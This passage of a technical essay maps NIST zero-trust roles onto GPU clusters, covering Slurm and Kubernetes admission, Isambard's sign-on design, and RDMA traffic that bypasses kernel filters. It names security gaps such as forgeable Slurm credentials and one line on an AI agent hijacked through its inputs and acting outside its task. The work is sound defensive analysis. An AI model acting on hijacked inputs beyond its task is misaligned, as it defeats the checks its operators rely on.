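# Where zero-trust decision and enforcement points go in a GPU cluster

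## The three zero-trust components and the traffic of a GPU cluster

Zero trust is an approach to computer security that checks each request for a resource, wherever it comes from, and keeps checking for as long as the access lasts. No person, program or machine gains access to anything just by being on the right network. The older practice was to put a barrier, usually a firewall, around an organisation's network and let anyone who had logged in move freely inside it, which meant that an intruder who got past the barrier could do the same.

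Gambo and Almulhem (2025), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a review of ten years of research, trace the idea to the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs who argued in the early 2000s against relying on network perimeters. John Kindervag, an analyst at Forrester Research, brought the name into use in 2010. The standard reference is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Special Publication, or SP, 800-207) by Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It names the components of a zero-trust system and the conditions a network must meet to support one.

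The three components were designed with offices in mind, where employees use laptops to open databases, email and cloud services. A GPU cluster instead consists of servers, each with several graphics processors (GPUs), joined by networks fast enough for hundreds or thousands of processors to work on a single job, such as training a large language model. For *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a practice guide to SP 800-207, NIST and 24 collaborators built 19 example systems from commercial products. These systems combine identity services, remote-access gateways and network segmentation tools, and the guide lists none of them as a GPU cluster. Researchers have applied the same components to other unusual networks. *Lightweight Zero Trust via Automotive SDN* (2026) maps them onto the network inside a car, following an earlier mapping onto 5G mobile networks. Doing the same for a GPU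 cluster means working out which part can make a decision, which can carry it out, and which can enforce it on the traffic.

### Engine, administrator and enforcement point

The policy engine (PE) decides whether a subject may use a resource. A subject is whoever or whatever makes the request, which Rose and colleagues treat as a combination of user, application and device. A resource may be data, a service or computing hardware. The engine runs a "trust algorithm" over several inputs: the request, the records of subjects and their privileges, the condition of the requesting machine (such as its software versions and patches), the resource's own requirements, and outside intelligence about current attacks. Some algorithms require every criterion to be met, while others compare a weighted score with a threshold. Algorithms also differ in whether they consider the subject's recent behaviour.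 If a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day asks for more than 100, an algorithm that evaluates each request alone may miss the change. One that uses history can raise an alert, but only if the points the traffic passes through report back to the engine.

The policy administrator (PA) carries out the policy engine's decision by configuring the enforcement points and issuing any credential the session needs, such as a token or key. The policy engine and PA together form the policy decision point (PDP), and some products combine them in one service. The policy enforcement point (PEP) sits on the traffic path and is responsible for "enabling, monitoring, and eventually terminating connections" between subject and resource.

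Suppose an employee's laptop needs a personnel database. A software agent on the laptop forwards the request to the administrator, which passes it to the engine. If the engine approves, the administrator sends an address, a port and a session key to the agent and to a gateway in front of the database so that the two can connect. Encrypted data then flows between them. The connection ends when the work is done, or earlier if the administrator orders it, for example after a time-out or a failed re-authentication.

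NIST wants to separate two kinds of communication in that sequence. Messages among the engine, the administrator and the enforcement points travel on a control plane. The personnel records travel on a data plane, over a path that may not exist until the control plane has set it up. Any single connection has a similar split between its control path, the steps that set it up, and its data path, the steps that then move data over it. The same gateway takes part in both paths in the laptop example, but in a GPU cluster they often run through different hardware, which causes much of the difficulty of placing a check.

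Behind every enforcement point is an implicit trust zone, where everything has the level of trust that the last check gave it. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport boarding area, where passengers who have passed the security checkpoint mix with employees and aircraft crew, and all of them are trusted. In NIST's words, a decision and enforcement point "cannot apply additional policies beyond its location in the flow of traffic", so the zone should be as small as possible and the check as close as possible to the resource. This also means that traffic that starts and ends inside one zone is not checked.

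Seven tenets set out what the whole arrangement should achieve:

1. Treat all data sources and computing services as resources.
2. Secure all communication, wherever on the network it takes place.
3. Grant access to each resource per session, with the least privileges the task needs.
4. Decide by dynamic policy, which takes in the observable state of the client, the application and the requesting machine.
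5. Monitor the integrity and security of every asset.
6. Authenticate and authorise strictly before access, and re-evaluate trust while it continues.
7. Collect as much information as possible about assets, networks and traffic, and use it to improve security.

Rose and colleagues call these tenets the ideal goal and accept that a given deployment may not meet all of them in pure form. The tenet on sessions allows a requester to have been evaluated "sometime recently" rather than directly before each transaction. A GPU cluster badly needs this flexibility. A design that checks a connection once and then lets a billion transfers run over it does not automatically violate the tenet, but NIST doesn't specify how long "recently" may last.

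The components can be arranged in four ways. In the agent and gateway model, used in the laptop example, the enforcement point is split between software on the subject's device and a gateway directly in front of the resource. This model suits organisations that manage their devices closely. The enclave model moves the gateway back to the boundary of a group of resources, such as a data centre, often because the resources cannot work with individual gateways. NIST notes that this gateway protects the group but may not be able to protect each resource in it, and that subjects may see resources they have no right to use. The portal model has no agent. Every request goes to a single gateway, which can collect little information about the requesting device and can examine it only while it is connected. In the sandbox model, vetted applications run on the device in compartments such as virtual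 machines or containers, and the enforcement point accepts requests only from those applications. The compartments are meant to protect the applications from a host that may be compromised.

### Four questions for any placement

Rose and colleagues describe what an enforcement point does and list ten requirements for the network around it. Four of those requirements (numbers 3, 4, 5 and 7), read together with the definition, yield a test for any proposed location. The test derives from NIST's text, but it is not NIST's own:

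1. Does all the traffic pass it?
2. Can it tell which subject sent the traffic?
3. Can the administrator change or end the session while it runs?
4. Is it out of the subject's reach?

Requirements 4 and 7 together call for complete enforcement. Nobody should be able to reach a resource without going through an enforcement point, and all business traffic should pass through one or more of them. NIST exempts some infrastructure, such as DNS servers. The

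 phrase "one or more" matters for a cluster because several partial checks can together make a complete one. A gateway that traffic can bypass is not enough unless something else monitors the bypass route.

The definition implies that the sender must be identified, since a connection "between a subject and an enterprise resource" has a subject at one end. Requirement 3 adds that the organisation should observe all traffic and extract facts about each connection, such as destination, time and device identity, for the engine to use. It does not require reading the contents. Rose and colleagues concede that analysis tools may be unable to read much of the traffic on a network, possibly most of it, and they fall back on source and destination addresses and similar data. So a component that cannot read a packet may still meet these requirements well if the packet carries a reliable label of its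 sender that is hard to forge. NIST does not accept a network card's hardware address, which a sender can fake, as proof of identity.

People most easily forget the part of the definition that covers control during the session. An enforcement point monitors and terminates connections as well as enabling them, so a component that opens a path and then drops out of it performs only one of the three functions. Under requirement 7, each enforcement point has a connection to the administrator, and under requirement 5 it exchanges messages on both planes.

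Only the question about the subject's reach goes further than the text it is based on. Requirement 5 bars ordinary machines from directly reaching the network that links the engine, administrator and enforcement points. It does not forbid putting an enforcement point on the subject's own machine, and the agent and gateway model puts half of one there. This is often tolerable on a managed office laptop, but cluster users run their own programs on the machines where the agent would run, and an agent cannot enforce policy against a user who can switch it off. The stricter reading therefore seems right here, though the answer will often be a matter of degree, since an enforcement point may be out of reach of an ordinary user but not of someone who has taken over the operating system.

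The automotive paper uses the seven tenets as its criteria instead. These are suited to judging a whole deployment, but several of them, such as monitoring every asset, are little help in deciding whether a particular switch or network card is a good place for a check.

Good answers to all four questions still leave two problems: delay and legitimate subjects that misbehave. NIST warns in another of its requirements that the decision and enforcement components become part of every business process, so any delay in reaching them delays the work. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a proposal for AI agents on high-performance computers, points out that existing zero-trust deployments check who requests access and in what context. An agent that an attacker has hijacked through its inputs can pass those checks while working outside its assigned task.

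### The parts of a GPU cluster

NIST also has a reference layout for machines of this kind, which divides a system into four zones (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024, *High-Performance Computing Security*, SP 800-223).

Users arrive in the access zone, the only one with a direct connection to outside networks. It contains login nodes (a node is one computer in the cluster), where users type commands and submit jobs, and often web portals and nodes for moving data in and out. The management zone holds the control nodes, which run services for identity, configuration, logging and monitoring, as well as the scheduler, a program such as Slurm or Kubernetes that decides which job gets which machines. Users send requests to the scheduler but have no reason to log in to the machines it runs on, and administrators can reach those machines only through extra controls. The high-performance computing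 zone is the pool of compute nodes that run the jobs. The data storage zone holds the file systems, the fastest of which spread each file over many servers so that many nodes can read and write at once.

A cluster with this layout already resembles two of NIST's zero-trust arrangements. The login node works as a portal, and everything behind it is one large enclave. A user who has logged in and obtained compute nodes is trusted within that enclave, like the passenger in the boarding area who has already passed security.

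Several networks connect the zones. A management network reaches a small controller in each machine that runs independently of the main processor and operating system, so an administrator can restart an unresponsive machine or install a new system on it. A high-performance network carries traffic among compute nodes and, in many systems, to storage. Other networks let users log in or share data. Guo and colleagues recommend separate physical networks as a means of access control. This is in slight tension with the rule in SP 800-207 that network location confers no trust, but the two are compatible if separation is understood to shrink the implicit trust zones without removing the trust between machines that share one.

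Those machines may well deserve suspicion. Guo and colleagues consider the sharing of compute nodes among users or tenants a major threat, and they warn that, depending on configuration, administrator rights on one compute node may amount to administrator rights everywhere. They also say that better security is hard to achieve because users value it only as long as it does not noticeably slow the machine. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) have since adapted 60 of NIST's general security controls to high-performance computing, including AI training, with that constraint in mind.

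Builders of AI clusters usually distinguish between a front-end and a back-end network. The front-end network links users, services and often storage to the nodes. The back-end network carries traffic between GPUs on different nodes and is much faster. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes an installation in which each GPU has 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) of bandwidth on the back end and 200 Gb/s on the front end.

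Real clusters of moderate size have similar networks. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 100 nodes with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs each. Every GPU has a 400 Gb/s network card close to it on the node's internal bus, and each node has two more 400 Gb/s ports for storage and a slow port for management. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 63 nodes, each with eight newer B200 GPUs and eight 400 Gb/s back-end ports, along with a separate 200 Gb/s storage network and a third network for management. The pattern also appears on AMD hardware. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes nodes with eight AMD GPUs and a 400 Gb/s card for each GPU. For nodes of the same design, *Folding Tensor and Sequence Parallelism for Memory-Efficient Transformer Training & Inference* (2026) lists an extra 200 Gb/s card for loading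 data and checkpoints.

Back-end traffic is harder to check because it uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which bypasses the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. Ordinary network traffic passes through the kernel, where a filter can examine each packet. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that this handling can become a bottleneck at hundreds of gigabits per second, and RDMA removes it from the data path. A program first asks the kernel to register a region of memory with the network card and to create a queue pair, the send and receive queues that form one end of the connection. Registration can also produce a memory key (rkey), a number that lets its holder read or write that region from another machine. After the two sides exchange these details, the program sends its transfer requests directly to the card, and the cards move data between the two memories without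 involving either kernel. GPUDirect RDMA, NVIDIA's extension, does the same with the GPU's own memory, so the data also skips the host's main memory. RDMA can run on InfiniBand, a fabric designed for it, or on Ethernet in a form called RoCE. Guo and colleagues note that RDMA transfers lose the kernel's protections. The kernel can refuse a program's requests during setup, but it does not check the transfers that follow.

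### One training job and its four flows

A training job on 64 nodes serves as an example for comparing the placements. Each node has eight GPUs, eight 400 Gb/s network cards on the back end, and separate ports for storage, user traffic and management. This setup is nearly the same as the Lablup cluster, with one more node. The job uses 512 GPUs. Each node can send 3.2 terabits per second (Tb/s) into the back end, for a total of 204.8 Tb/s, or 25.6 terabytes per second. The job depends on four traffic flows that have little in common.

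The first flow, job submission, involves very little traffic. A user connects to a login node, at SAKURAONE through a virtual private network, and asks the scheduler for 64 nodes. The scheduler grants the request and has the job's processes started on each node. Everything the job does later depends on that approval. Of the four flows, this one is most like a laptop opening a database, because a person with an identity requests a resource and a program between them can refuse.

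Then the job reads its training data from storage, and at intervals it writes checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which it can resume after a failure. This traffic comes in bursts. Lablup recorded 523 checkpoint events in 55 days. While saving, the cluster wrote at about 40 gigabytes per second on average, or 16 per cent of the storage system's maximum. Reloading after a restart averaged about 150 gigabytes per second. The storage system could write at most 250 gigabytes per second, roughly a hundredth of what the back end of the example can carry. A check on the way to storage therefore has far less traffic to handle than one on the back end. It is also clear where to put the check, since all of this traffic begins or ends at the storage system.

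Most back-end traffic is gradient exchange between nodes. In each training step, every GPU uses its own share of the data to compute gradients, which are proposed changes to the model's parameters. The GPUs must combine these gradients across all the nodes before the next step, and they do so by RDMA, from GPU memory to GPU memory. The exchange is synchronous, so one slow node stalls the entire job, as Lablup points out. A check that delays one node's transfers therefore delays the other 63 nodes as well.

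The last flow stays within the node, or within the rack in larger designs. GPUs there split the computation within a single layer of the model and constantly exchange intermediate results over dedicated links (NVLink in NVIDIA's machines, Infinity Fabric in AMD's). On Lablup's nodes, NVLink gives each GPU 1.8 terabytes per second, counting both directions, about eighteen times what its 400 Gb/s network card can carry. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) notes in passing that this traffic bypasses the network fabric entirely. A check in a network card or back-end switch therefore cannot identify the senders of these transfers or cut them off.

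## Schedulers and orchestrators as decision points

A cluster's scheduler already does much of what NIST asks of a decision point, but the traffic that follows its approval does not pass through it, as it would through an office gateway. A majority of the TOP500 supercomputers run Slurm, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from SchedMD, the company that develops it. Kubernetes, which manages software packaged in containers, is common in clusters that grew out of cloud services. The 64-node training job takes a different route through each.

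### The job's path through Slurm

Slurm consists of a central controller and a daemon, or background program, on every compute node. When a user requests nodes, the request reaches the controller with the user's numeric user and group IDs attached, and the controller needs proof that these are genuine. SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* describes two services that can supply this proof, the older MUNGE and a plugin included in Slurm since version 23.11. According to the documentation for version 25.11, both still require every host in the cluster to share a cryptographic key.

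Authentication here only supplies information for the decision, a role NIST's practice guide calls a policy information point. It identifies a Unix account but provides nothing about the person's laptop or how they logged in. The shared key is also a risk. SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* warns that anyone with root access (full administrator rights) on a machine that holds the key can read it and run jobs as root on the cluster.

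The controller then acts as the policy engine. According to SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide*, it first calls any submission plugins, which contain code that a site can write to change or reject requests. It then checks the request against the rules for that user. Some rules belong to partitions, which are groups of nodes with their own permitted users, time limits and job sizes. Others belong to accounts, so a research group might be limited in how many GPUs it can hold at once. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* states that account limits have no effect until an administrator turns on enforcement.

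Even then, the limits can have gaps. Suppose a site allows each user one GPU of the type "tesla". A user who asks for two GPUs without naming a type can still receive two Teslas, because the limit applies only to requests that name the type. SchedMD attributes this to a design limitation and offers a short submission plugin that rejects any GPU request without a type.

If the job is valid and has the highest priority, the controller picks 64 nodes, taking the network's layout into account. Otherwise the job waits in a queue. Picking nodes is closer to the work of a policy administrator than a policy engine, because the user already has permission.

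The controller acts more clearly as an administrator when it issues credentials. To start the training program, a launch command requests a job step, and the controller returns a signed credential that lists the step's resources. The command sends the credential to the daemon on the first node, which verifies the signature and forwards the request to the other 63 nodes. Each daemon checks that nobody has since cancelled the job, then starts a manager process. That process configures any network settings the job needs (on Slingshot fabrics, a label that confines the job's traffic), switches to the user's account and runs the program.

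The node daemon is the enforcement point for starting and ending processes, but it does not examine the packets those processes send. SchedMD kept the controller out of the launch itself to reduce the controller's load.

Sites can connect other enforcement points to this sequence. SchedMD's *Prolog and Epilog Guide* describes scripts that run on the controller's machine when it allocates a job, and others that run, normally as root, on each compute node before the job's first step there. These scripts could add a firewall rule or mount a project's storage directory before any user code runs, and matching scripts could reverse the change afterwards.

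Users can also bypass the scheduler, because Slurm does not by itself stop them from logging in to compute nodes directly. A site that wants every user to go through the controller has to install a separate module, which refuses a user's login to any node that Slurm has not assigned to them.

### The same job in Kubernetes

Kubernetes users send their requests to a central API server. The training job would become 64 pods, each needing eight GPUs. A pod is one or more containers that run together on a node.

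| Step | What happens to the training job | Zero-trust role |
|---|---|---|
| API authentication | The API server identifies the sender from a certificate or token, or rejects the request | Source of information |
| Role-based access | Rules state whether this sender may create this kind of object in this namespace, a named division of the cluster | Policy engine |
| Admission policies | Further modules read the full description and can change or reject it | Policy engine |
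| Scheduling | The scheduler picks a node with eight free GPUs for each pod | Policy administrator |
| Node agent | The kubelet, an agent on each node, starts the containers and later stops them | Policy enforcement point |
| Device allocation | A plugin reports the node's GPUs, and the kubelet opens the assigned ones to the container | Source of information (plugin), enforcement point (kubelet) |

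The API server is itself an enforcement point, but only for requests to the API. Traffic between the pods does not pass through it.

According to the Kubernetes documentation, authentication succeeds as soon as one module recognises the sender, and authorisation succeeds as soon as one module permits the request. At admission, a single rejection ends the request. An outside policy engine added at the authorisation step may therefore be unable to block a request that a looser module permits, so a veto is easier to place at admission. But admission modules do not act on requests that only read data, so rules about who may read stored passwords have to go into authorisation.

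Admission modules can also read the contents of a request. An authorisation rule can allow a user to create pods in a project's namespace, and an admission policy can then refuse a pod that requests 16 GPUs or direct use of the host's network. However, users often submit a job object, from which a Kubernetes controller creates the pods under its own service account. The request to create each pod then carries the controller's name instead of the user's, so policies about people need to apply to the job object or the namespace.

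The kubelet has its own API, and Kubernetes' *API Access Control* lists kubelet authentication and authorisation as a separate topic. An administrator who secures only the API server leaves the kubelet API on every node unsecured.

### What the schedulers weigh

Both systems consider far fewer factors than NIST's trust algorithm, which also uses the condition of the requesting device, threat intelligence and the subject's past behaviour. They decide by criteria, so a request that breaks a rule fails or waits, and any other request goes ahead. Slurm can also compute a score from factors such as a job's age, its size and the group's fair share of the machine, but the score determines the order of the queue, so a low score delays a job without forbidding it.

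Slurm does use one kind of history, an account's past consumption. A site can cap the GPU-minutes that an account uses across past, present and future jobs, with older use counting for less over time. When the account reaches the cap, Slurm kills its running jobs, unless the site has set it to let started jobs finish. But past consumption shows little about behaviour. If a thief uses a researcher's login to submit a job of the usual size, the records look the same as if the researcher had submitted it. NIST concedes that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account can reach.

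A submission plugin could take some behaviour into account, for example by rejecting a 64-node request from an account that has never used more than one node. Slurm already does a limited check of the machines' condition and will not schedule work on a node with less memory or fewer processors than its configuration requires. This catches broken hardware, but a compromised node can easily pass, and finding one takes monitoring on the node itself.

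### After admission

A scheduler approves a job for a period of time because its controller is not on the job's data path and cannot examine later transfers. Revoking approval during a job is also disruptive, since withdrawing one node from a 64-node job stops the other 63. Slurm requires a new credential for every job step, but a training run may be a single step that lasts for weeks. Slurm's submission plugins run only when someone submits or modifies a job, so a job that has waited four days in the queue can start on a four-day-old plugin decision, even though the controller rechecks resource limits before starting it.

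The scheduler can still act after a job starts, and cancelling the job is the closest it comes to what NIST calls terminating a session. Slurm's controller notifies the daemons on the job's nodes. The daemons signal the processes to exit, wait for a set interval and then kill any that remain. An administrator can also delete the record that links a user to an account, and Slurm then immediately cancels all running and pending jobs under that record. Lowering a limit does not cancel running jobs. In Kubernetes, removing a user's role blocks the user's next request, but pods already running continue until someone deletes them.

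Other actions are weaker than their names suggest. Suspending a Slurm job resembles the pause that NIST allows the administrator to impose while a subject authenticates again. Suspension freezes the job's processes, but it does not cut off RDMA, because their memory stays registered with the network cards. Draining a node in Slurm keeps new work away and lets the current job finish, whereas the Kubernetes command of the same name evicts the pods. Taking a node down does not revoke a job's approval either, because Slurm typically requeues a batch job after a failure and runs it again, as SchedMD explains.

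A time limit on jobs bounds the age of an admission decision. If the training job may run for at most 24 hours, it has to save a checkpoint, end, and pass admission again each day, which adds only the time to reload and any wait in the queue. Judging by Lablup's checkpoint record, jobs of this kind probably save often enough for a daily restart to be practical. However, the restart checks the account and not the person, because a script can resubmit the job while its owner is asleep.

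### A policy engine inside the scheduler or outside it

The scheduler is a good place to keep the decision because its controller already holds the accounts, the queue and the state of every node, and can carry out a decision without waiting for another service. This arrangement is probably enough for a single organisation whose rules mostly concern shares of the machine.

The alternative is a separate policy engine that the scheduler queries. It can use staff records, device checks and threat reports that a scheduler does not have, and it can apply the same rules to the cluster, the storage system and the web portal. It also separates the people who write access rules from the people who run the queue, which is useful because NIST lists administrators who can change the engine's rules, by mistake or without approval, as a threat to a zero-trust system.

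Consulting an outside engine at each submission is awkward in Slurm. Submission scripts are usually written in Lua and run inside the controller while it holds internal locks, and only one copy can run at a time. SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API* warns that this blocks most of the controller's concurrent work. If every script waited 50 milliseconds for an answer, the cluster could accept at most 20 submissions a second, and an engine that took ten seconds to respond would nearly halt the controller. The 50-millisecond delay would hardly matter for one large training job, but it would be noticeable at a site with thousands of small ones. Kubernetes supports an outside engine better because it can send authorisation and admission requests to a remote service through a webhook (a call over the network).

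The policy engine can also decide access in advance and write the result into the account records that Slurm already checks, instead of evaluating each submission. To withdraw a project's access, the engine would delete the project's records, and Slurm would cancel its jobs. This seems better for Slurm, because a slow or broken engine would delay policy changes but not stop the queue. However, the engine doesn't evaluate individual jobs, so rules about a job's contents still need a plugin.

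### Sign-on and zero trust at Isambard

The UK's Isambard facilities in Bristol also make the main decision about a person before Slurm is involved. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes the design for Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 NVIDIA GPUs, and the smaller Isambard 3. The designers wanted researchers to log in with their university accounts, and they could not readily isolate users in virtual machines because the systems have to deliver the hardware's full speed.

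Researchers get access through a project that has a time limit and a resource limit. The project's principal investigator invites them through a web portal, and registration fails for anyone without authorisation, even if a university vouches for their identity. To connect from a laptop, a researcher runs a small program that opens a login page. An identity broker authenticates the researcher through their university, or through a separate provider if their employer is outside the academic federation, as the UK AI Safety Institute was. The portal then confirms that the researcher has access and supplies a list of their Unix accounts. A certificate authority puts the list into a short-lived certificate, which lets the researcher pass through a locked-down relay server to a login node, the only place where they can submit a job to Slurm.

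In zero-trust terms, the broker and portal together are the policy engine, the certificate authority is the policy administrator, and the relay and login node are enforcement points. Slurm remains a second decision point behind them. The two decision points fit together well because each person at Isambard has a different Unix account for each project. Slurm authenticates little more than an account number, but that number also identifies the project, so rules for one project need not affect the same person's work in another.

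The sign-on services run in a public cloud, away from the computers, to limit the damage from a breach. Administrators have separate identities with hardware keys, reach the management network through their own private network, and take on roles that expire. No account has administrator rights everywhere. These controls don't replace the key that Slurm's hosts share, which is based on older and looser assumptions about who can be root.

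Isambard also has kill switches that let people outside its team cut off a flagged user's connection or, in an extreme case, shut the relay to everyone. But a batch job already in Slurm does not depend on its owner's connection, so to stop it someone must also cancel it in the scheduler.

Alam and colleagues built the system in less than six months and tested it at a workshop where 45 trainees ran notebooks at the same time. The workshop suggests that people can use the system, but it isn't evidence that the system withstands attack. They report that the many zones can confuse people and will be hard to scale. They also report that encryption, which protects the whole login process, is not yet widely adopted in high-performance networks and parallel file systems. The strictest checks at Isambard therefore apply to logins, which carry the least traffic.

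### When the decision point fails

NIST warns that a compromised policy administrator could grant access that the rules forbid. In Slurm, whoever controls the controller can issue valid credentials for any user on any node. The node daemons do not prevent this, because they check a credential's signature but not why it was issued.

The attacker may not need to compromise the controller. With a shared key, any node that can verify a credential can also forge one. Root access on a single compute node then amounts to control of the decision point, and the enforcement point fails the test of being out of the subject's reach. Since version 24.05, administrators using Slurm's own plugin can keep several keys in one file and replace them without restarting the whole cluster at once. This shortens the life of a stolen key, but every node can still forge credentials. Kubernetes reduces this risk because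 each kubelet can have its own certificate, so taking over one node does not yield a key that works for all of them. A compromised API server, however, is as serious as a compromised Slurm controller.

According to NIST, resources cannot connect to each other without the policy administrator, so an attack that makes it unreachable can halt an organisation's work. A training job already running is less exposed, since its traffic does not pass through the controller. In *How to configure a Backup controller* (Sveinsson, 2018), the SchedMD engineer Michael Hinton replied that running jobs should continue while the controller is down. In 2020 a customer reported to SchedMD that when switching to a backup controller took longer than usual, a job that needed the controller for its next step failed, while the other jobs continued.

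New work stops because the controller cannot accept jobs or issue credentials, and the node daemons do not start anything without a valid credential. SchedMD's *running parallel jobs is failing without munge* (2014) includes log entries from a daemon that could not reach the authentication service and rejected a launch because of an invalid credential. Slurm therefore fails closed for new jobs but open for jobs that are already running.

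Failing open avoids interrupting a 512-GPU job, but it also helps an attacker whose job is already running. The controller has to notify the nodes to cancel a job or enforce its time limit. While the controller is down, an administrator has to kill the job's processes on each node or block its traffic in the network. So a denial-of-service attack on the scheduler can keep a malicious job running as well as block legitimate ones.

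NIST recommends replicating the decision point in several places, and Slurm supports backup controllers, which need access to the same saved state as the primary controller. The primary writes this state every five seconds by default, or less often when there are many jobs, so a crash can lose recent changes. A careless recovery can do more harm than the outage. SchedMD warns that Slurm cancels the queued and running jobs if a controller starts without access to the saved state.

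## Host agents and the limits of kernel checks

Once a job is running, its traffic no longer involves the scheduler, so any check on that traffic has to happen elsewhere. The closest place is the compute node, where an operator can install a host agent, a program that watches or restricts the jobs on the node. The agent can configure several Linux kernel controls. These work well on traffic that passes through the kernel, but most of a training job's bytes bypass it.

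Software on the node can intervene in five places, and each sees a different part of the job:

| Place | Launch messages | Storage traffic | Gradient exchange | GPU to GPU inside the node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet filters in the kernel | Every packet | Every packet over ordinary IP, none over RDMA | Nothing | Nothing |
| Permissions on device files | Nothing | For RDMA, the opening of the network card | The opening of the network card | The opening of the GPUs |
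| RDMA control group | Nothing | For RDMA, the number of objects in use | The number of objects in use | Nothing |
| Security-module hooks | Connection setup | Connection setup | On InfiniBand, the choice of partition | Nothing |
| An RDMA library inside the process | Nothing | For RDMA, setup calls | Setup calls | Nothing |

The entries for RDMA storage apply when the job's own processes open the connection. A storage client inside the kernel opens its own connections, and the device permissions, the control group and the library do not cover them.

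### Packet filters and container network policies

The kernel must identify which application an ordinary packet belongs to and wake that application before delivering the packet, as Red Hat's *Configuring InfiniBand and RDMA networks* explains. Along the way, a firewall rule or an eBPF program, a small piece of code that an administrator loads into the running kernel, can drop the packet. Such a filter does well on the four questions for any traffic it sees. It examines each packet, its rules can change while the job runs, and an ordinary user cannot remove it.

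Kubernetes' *Network Policies* describes the Kubernetes form of these rules, which specify the pods, namespaces and addresses a pod may exchange traffic with over TCP, UDP or SCTP. A separate network plugin enforces the rules, usually with packet filters in each node's kernel. If the plugin does not support them, Kubernetes still accepts the rules, but they have no effect.

These policies can miss the gradient exchange when it runs over RDMA. RoCEv2, the version of RoCE that works across routers, wraps RDMA messages in UDP packets addressed to port 4791, and the policies apply to UDP. But according to NVIDIA's *RDMA over Converged Ethernet*, the network card handles RoCE entirely in hardware. The traffic bypasses the card's ordinary Ethernet driver and does not appear in the standard Ethernet counters, so even a correct kernel rule blocking UDP port 4791 may never match a packet. The mismatch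 is more obvious on InfiniBand, where native RDMA messages are not IP packets at all.

Broadcom's *UDP packet destined for VM over port 4791 is not seen* documents a case where this happened by accident. A virtual machine sent ordinary UDP traffic from port 4791, so replies came back to that port. The machine never received them, and a packet capture on the host did not show them either. The card had RDMA enabled and treated every packet for port 4791 as RDMA.

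A host agent can get some information about RoCE traffic from the card, which keeps separate counters for it on each port. When one job holds the whole node, as the training job does, the agent can attribute those totals to the job. The totals could show a sudden rise in traffic, but not who received it.

Some pods get a second network interface through SR-IOV, which makes one physical card appear as several virtual cards. Red Hat's *Hardware networks* describes preview support for network policies on these interfaces. The policies work only with cards that use a kernel driver, and they exclude applications built on DPDK, another way of bypassing the kernel. Google Cloud's *RDMA network profiles* describes filtering in the provider's network instead of on the node, with a restricted set of firewall rules for RoCE. Those networks allow all traffic in both directions until someone adds a rule.

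Network policies have gaps even for ordinary IP traffic. Kubernetes does not define how they apply to pods that use the node's own network, and most plugins treat such a pod's traffic as the node's. An admission policy that rejects these pods closes that gap. Another gap is that a running transfer may continue after an administrator removes permission for it, because whether a policy change affects open connections depends on the plugin.

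Ojea and Bongiovanni (2025) report in *Unlocking High-Performance AI/ML in Kubernetes with DRANet and RDMA* that some eBPF programs on a network interface can severely slow AI workloads. Their tool, DraNet, lets users turn these programs off in the job's description. That is reasonable for performance tuning, but if one of the programs were a security filter, a subject could switch off its own enforcement point. An operator who relies on eBPF for access control should use an admission policy to reserve this setting for administrators.

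### Kernel checks on RDMA setup

For RDMA, the kernel can refuse only the setup commands, which *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) calls control verbs. The simplest way to refuse them is to keep a process from opening the network card's device file. *MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that every RDMA control command goes through an open device file, so a process that cannot open the file cannot set up a connection. Permissions on GPU device files work similarly, and they are the only control in the table that affects traffic between GPUs inside the node.

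The kernel enforces this check strictly, but only when a process opens the card. After that, the process can request a connection to any machine. Its child processes inherit the open file, and it can pass the file to other processes without another check. The check also can't separate pods that share a device, a setup that OKD, the community edition of Red Hat's container platform, lists as one way to configure GPUDirect RDMA.

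A container may also have access to the RDMA card even when its IP network is carefully restricted. Linux gives containers private views of the network, called network namespaces (unrelated to the namespaces that divide a Kubernetes cluster). Pandit's *rdma-system(8)* describes a shared mode, in which every network namespace can use an RDMA device, and an exclusive mode, in which only one can. The manual page distributed by Arch Linux adds that an administrator should choose exclusive mode before creating any namespaces, because the switch fails if some are already active.

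Kernel developers have recently tightened these checks. NVIDIA's *Linux Kernel Patch Support for ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9* lists changes in Linux 6.17 that assign an RDMA device to a network namespace as soon as the kernel allocates it. Other patches in the list check whether a process has raw network access privilege in its own user namespace before certain operations on queue pairs and traffic rules.

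Control groups limit how much of a resource a set of processes can use. The Linux kernel documentation's *RDMA Controller* defines two limits per device, one on open handles to the card and one on RDMA objects, which include queue pairs, completion queues and registered memory regions. Romanovsky (2026), in *RDMA/cgroup*, a message to the kernel's developers, describes a control group as controlling how many resources a task may consume. A control group does not determine which machines the task may reach.

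The kernel check closest to a zero-trust decision belongs to SELinux, a security module that applies a central policy ordinary users cannot override. Jurgens (2017), in *SELinux support for Infiniband RDMA*, proposed hooks where the kernel consults SELinux about InfiniBand partitions. A partition is a group of ports that may communicate with each other, identified by a 16-bit partition key. Despite its name, the key is not secret and has no cryptographic role. A central service called the subnet manager assigns partitions to ports, and the SELinux policy sets which processes may use which partitions.

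The kernel checks permission when a program initialises a queue pair, because the program must then name a port and a partition. The design also records which queue pairs use which partition. When the policy changes, the kernel checks them again and can reset any that have lost permission. Unusually for a host control, this can end an RDMA connection without killing the process that owns it.

The hook still leaves everything inside a partition unchecked. If the training job and another job share a partition, SELinux permits both to use it and does not control which of their processes connect to each other. RoCE has no subnet manager, so an operator there has no equivalent assignment of partitions to build on. (Slingshot's driver makes a comparable check for containers, using the label that confines a job's traffic on that fabric, the virtual network identifier or VNI.)

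### Wang and colleagues' argument for a check inside the process

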